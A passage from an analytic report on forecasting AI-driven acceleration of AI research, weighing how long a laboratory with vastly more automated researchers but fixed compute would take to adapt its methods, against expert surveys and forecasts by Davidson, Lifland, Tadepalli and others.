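The second test would need a new problem, since the agents would otherwise benefit from remembering the answers to the first. The underlying model would have to stay the same, so that gains from a better model were not mistaken for gains from a better method. A comparison group could spend the month on ordinary research to show how much of the gain came from practice. The experimenter should also record how much compute the redesign used and how long the agents waited for results, because the earlier estimates of adaptation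 time depend on both.

Nobody appears to have published a full version of any of these experiments. METR's pilot randomized which AI model people used, not how much compute they had. While preparing its July study, METR increased the number of chips per agent from eight to 32. The agents then spent money on thinking at about twice the rate and seemed to run slightly more ambitious experiments, but METR describes these as informal observations. Prime Intellect compares models after equal numbers of hours, experiments or tokens, but every run had eight chips. None of these studies gave agents time to redesign their workflow and then retested them.

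Researchers outside the large companies could afford to run all three designs on NanoGPT. However, a speedrun test takes only minutes, so the agents would spend little time waiting and could adapt much faster than they would in frontier research. OpenRSI, a new benchmark project, plans larger tasks, including one in pretraining that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run, about 11 times the chip-hours of Fable 5's speedrun. A test run at 1% of the compute of today's largest training runs would need roughly 40 times as much compute as that pretraining task, and only a few companies could afford enough of those runs for an experiment.

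## Expert judgments and calibrated forecasts

No experiment has yet measured how long a laboratory would take to adapt to a thousand times more labor with the same chips, so forecasters rely on the intuitions of AI researchers and on models built to answer other questions. Nearly all of them make some assumption about adaptation, but of the forecasts below, only Davidson's includes a time for it, "days or weeks".

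### What better researchers are worth

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers for the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They asked how much faster a company would progress if its researchers were all as good as its best employee than if they were all as good as its median one. The median guess, which Davidson reports in his Forethought note, was a factor of six.

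The sixfold gain that the eight expected is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4. If a better researcher were just equivalent to several ordinary ones, even an infinite number of ordinary researchers could not produce that gain at that ρ. It would take about 100 times as many researchers at ρ = −0.2, and 36 times as many in the Cobb-Douglas case.

It seems more likely that the respondents meant that the best researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one. Such gains are possible at any value of ρ, so the survey provides little evidence about how well labor replaces compute. It does support the view that the quality of automated researchers matters more than their number. However, the survey had only eight respondents, and it asked them to compare two companies that were already operating, without asking how long it would take to get from one to the other.

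### A company of slower researchers

In the online discussion of Davidson's note, the commenter who imagined a company of slow-thinking aliens, progressing at perhaps a tenth of OpenAI's speed, also made the reverse argument. If a company's staff think ten times faster than people and are all as good as today's best, the commenter argued, it should progress at least ten times faster than OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland make a similar argument with three companies that have the same compute, one slow, one normal and one automated. They argue that anyone who expects the slow company to do far worse than the normal one should expect the automated company to do far better.

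The symmetry holds only if labor and compute are good substitutes. Suppose the slow company has a fiftieth of the normal company's labor and the automated company has fifty times as much. With ρ at 0, the slow company progresses at a seventh of the normal pace and the automated company at seven times the normal pace. With ρ at −0.4, the slow company progresses at a fourteenth of the normal pace and the automated company at only 3.5 times the normal pace. So someone can believe that the slow company would progress very slowly without expecting a similarly large speedup from the automated one.

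The argument's stronger point is that it would be a coincidence if more labor stopped helping just above the number of staff that companies happen to have. To illustrate this, the commenter imagined a world with today's chips and a single slow, average researcher called Bob. A forecaster in that world could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent AIs would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob, although real companies already outpace him by far more than that.

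Davidson replied that the formula's equal weights would be wrong in Bob's world. Bob can't use the chips he has, so his employer would pay almost nothing for more. Real companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, who keep asking for more chips. This suggests both inputs matter today.

Existing methods could also explain the coincidence, because companies developed them for the staff and chips they had, just as each technique in Jones's model suits one particular mix of inputs. The gains from extra labor would then run out fairly close to the present mix while the methods stayed the same, and further from it once they changed. The coincidence is therefore strong evidence against a permanent ceiling of 5.7 but only weak evidence against a temporary one.

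The slow company's pace also depends on whether it has had time to adapt. If OpenAI's researchers slowed down tenfold overnight, many of its chips would sit idle. A company that had always employed slow thinkers would presumably have found other uses for its chips, such as automated searches. Davidson mentions evolution as an extreme case of searching with an enormous number of trials and almost no thought. On labor alone, the formula gives the unprepared company about a quarter of OpenAI's pace (ρ = −0.4) and the adapted company about a third (ρ = 0). Nobody's intuition is precise enough to distinguish a quarter from a third, so the thought experiment can't separate the short-run elasticity from the long-run one.

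### Intuitions about methods that don't exist yet

Davidson bases his range for ρ more on this kind of judgment than on economic data. He says economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

He formed these estimates by considering what abundant labor could do and talking to AI researchers. The possibilities he lists include running smaller experiments, designing experiments better, stopping runs early and finding entirely new kinds of algorithm. Most of these are changes of method, so his range for ρ applies to a laboratory that has already adapted its methods. The "days or weeks" figure is a separate guess, and the range is not evidence for it.

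Researchers can judge some of the listed methods from experience, such as stopping bad runs early, which they already do. They have much less evidence about methods nobody has tried, and they have been wrong even about methods they used every day. For example, the field followed Kaplan's scaling rule for two years before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it.

Automated researchers would have to develop judgment about the new methods too. One participant in the discussion argued that research judgment goes out of date as a field advances, and researchers renew it only through contact with experiments at the frontier. Davidson answered that AIs can pool their experience. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might see ten of them, while every copy of an AI could learn from all 1,000. Automated researchers would therefore learn much faster from a set of results,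 but someone would still have to run the experiments.

Davidson also suggested how a sceptic might defend a low ceiling without relying on a shortage of chips. If experiments have to follow one another and can't run faster than a certain speed, progress might rise in proportion to research effort at first and then only with its logarithm. He doesn't believe this, because the same formula would imply that expanding research in other sciences eventually becomes pointless, which he says has never happened, and because the sceptic would have to assume that the change comes just above the present level of effort. But he accepts that waiting for experiments in sequence will slow research to some extent. The growth in labor and compute since 2012, which he found persuasive against a low ρ, doesn't address this problem.

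### How far experts disagree

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants came from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Those with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better than AI at some important things.

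Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. Some imagined an "explosion", in which faster progress soon removes whatever is holding research back. Others imagined a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating. Others thought of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts set the pace. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do yet.

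The explosion picture more or less assumes quick adaptation. None of the four pictures has a long delay followed by an explosion, which a slow but successful redesign would produce. An observer could easily mistake the first year or two of that delay for a fizzle.

The workshop's most discouraging finding is that new evidence may not settle the dispute. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side could attribute this to a lack of general intelligence and the other to a problem with the software tools that would soon go away. The same disagreement could arise over adaptation. If a laboratory with a thousand times the labor were stuck at five times today's pace, a sceptic would say that it had reached its maximum pace and a believer that it hadn't finished reorganizing. Forecasters can limit this disagreement by stating how long they expect adaptation to take. If the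 laboratory were still at the same pace after six months, nobody could defend a forecast of "days or weeks".

### What the calibrated models leave out

The main forecasts come from a fairly small group of people. Basil Halperin, for instance, worked on both the growth model by Davidson and colleagues and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so we shouldn't treat their results as independent.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* begins by objecting to the usual models, which simply count researchers and so imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli divides research into tasks instead. For an explosion, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck, which he calls capability. It also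 has to get more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

He measures both against the growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07, just above the 1 that an explosion requires. The capability return, which he derives from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, is 3.45. Both figures are uncertain, so he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges. An explosion followed in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability alone grew fast enough.

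Tadepalli says that the 49% is "not the probability" of an explosion. He leaves experimental compute out of his model and assumes that the company always divides its people and chips optimally among tasks, so nobody in the model waits for an experiment or has to learn a new way of working. If an explosion also required enough experiments, the 49% could only stay the same or fall.

Adaptation may still affect the result through the estimate of efficiency growth. Tadepalli combines four estimates, which range from 9% to more than threefold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training, and would alone give an efficiency return of about 0.1. Explosions occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. If a laboratory's supply of chips stopped growing, its efficiency growth might fall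 towards the low end at first and recover as it found methods suited to the chips it had.

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity per capability point, compared with roughly 9% so far. The threshold follows from two estimates. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and finding the next doubling takes about twice as much research effort. Gains of about 15% per point, compounded over 4.5 points, nearly double research productivity, which is almost enough to offset the extra effort.

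They treat people, experimental compute and the chips that run AI researchers as parts of a single total of research effort. Using older estimates, they calculate that one more point of capability is worth as much as having 15 to 30% more AI researchers. They measure how much AI researchers contribute to the total by their share of research spending. For one point to meet the threshold of adding 15% to total research effort, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if a point is worth 30% more of them, and all of it if a point is worth 15% more.

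A budget like that is hard to imagine while experiments use most of a laboratory's compute. It would probably require redesigning research methods so that labor could better substitute for experiments.

The problem applies less to Davidson and colleagues' simulated singularity, because economic growth pays for more research and the stock of chips can grow.

### A forecast that moved in three months

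Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, give the most aggressive of the recent forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AIs than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

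Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then use several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
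| Extending the growing benefit of each capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The trend-based methods make no separate assumption about compute or adaptation. They implicitly assume that whatever produced the recent trend will continue, including a growing supply of chips and several years of gradual changes in method. That is reasonable for predicting when a superhuman researcher will arrive, since companies will probably keep adding chips until then, but less reasonable for predicting what happens afterwards on a fixed stock of chips. Lifland and colleagues also use a simple model of Davidson's, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only explosion happens at all, so that part of their forecast assumes an answer to this report's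 main question.

The speed of the revision is a reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now believe had happened by November.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results make the older forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite look low. In August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute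 would be growing three times as fast by 2029. By contrast, in May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to forecasts based on the length of benchmark tasks. He calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks overstates the length of the tasks that AI completes reliably by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google.

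Naam's criticism could also affect Tadepalli's capability figure, which uses the same kind of benchmark. But only the growth rate matters for that figure, and capability would still be sufficient unless the length of tasks grew less than a third as fast as Tadepalli assumes. None of these track records tests anyone's judgment about adaptation, because companies were adding chips throughout.

### Two months or two years

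In the earlier example, a laboratory with a thousand times the labor progresses at 4.9 times today's pace until it has adapted and at 31.6 times afterwards. If adaptation takes two months, software improves by more than 13 orders of magnitude in the first year, far above the five in Davidson's definition of an explosion. If adaptation takes two years, software improves by only about 2.5 orders of magnitude in the first year. The gap is large enough to remain after accounting for much of what the example leaves out, such as ideas getting harder to find.

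On the same assumptions, the laboratory has to finish adapting within about ten months to meet Davidson's definition in the first year. It has about five months to achieve ten years of overall AI progress in one year, an outcome to which Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance in their Forethought paper. That doesn't leave time for many attempts. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson identify the two main obstacles to an explosion as the months it can take to train each new generation of AI and the fixed supply of compute for experiments, though they consider workarounds plausible.

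| Forecast | Research compute | Adaptation time | Effect of two years instead of two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, Davidson: 10–40% chance of an explosion | Probably a weak limit | Days or weeks | Large |
| Forethought, Davidson and Houlden: about 60% for three years of progress in one, 20% for ten | Never a hard limit | None | Large |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% for AI better than top experts before 2028 | Implicit in recent trends | Implicit in recent trends | Moderate |
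| Davidson and colleagues: simulated singularity within six years | Can grow with the economy | None | Small |
| Cunningham and colleagues: 15% per point needed, about 9% observed | Part of total research effort | None | Same threshold, probably reached later |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: 49% of draws | Left out | None | None |

Davidson and Houlden's percentages would change most. They count from the point when AI can replace a company's researchers, and if adaptation took two years, the company would still be using the old methods throughout the first year. Three years of overall progress in that year would require software to advance six times as fast as it does now, so a laboratory limited to 4.9 times would narrowly miss even that.

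Davidson's 10–40% would also fall sharply if the explosion had to come in the year after full automation. He has said that he meant any one-year period, though he was imagining one around that time. A later explosion could still count, but at the recent rate the world's AI computing capacity would have grown about elevenfold by then, so software would no longer be the only cause. The laboratory would also have improved its software by nearly five orders of magnitude before it finished adapting. That is about as much improvement as Davidson's definition requires, but it would have taken two years instead of one.

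All of this depends on how rigid today's methods are. If ρ is already −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labor is just about enough for an explosion even if the methods don't adapt.

The forecast from Lifland and colleagues would change less. Their extrapolation of the recent trend reaches a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, even without further acceleration from automation. Slow adaptation would mainly reduce the chance that AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything in the few months left before 2028. For Davidson and colleagues, a two-year delay would be modest in a process that takes about six years, and the chip supply could keep growing during the delay.

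Tadepalli's 49% estimate would not change with how quickly research methods adapt, because he defines an explosion by whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run. Under that definition, a laboratory that took twenty years to adapt would count the same as one that adapted in an afternoon.
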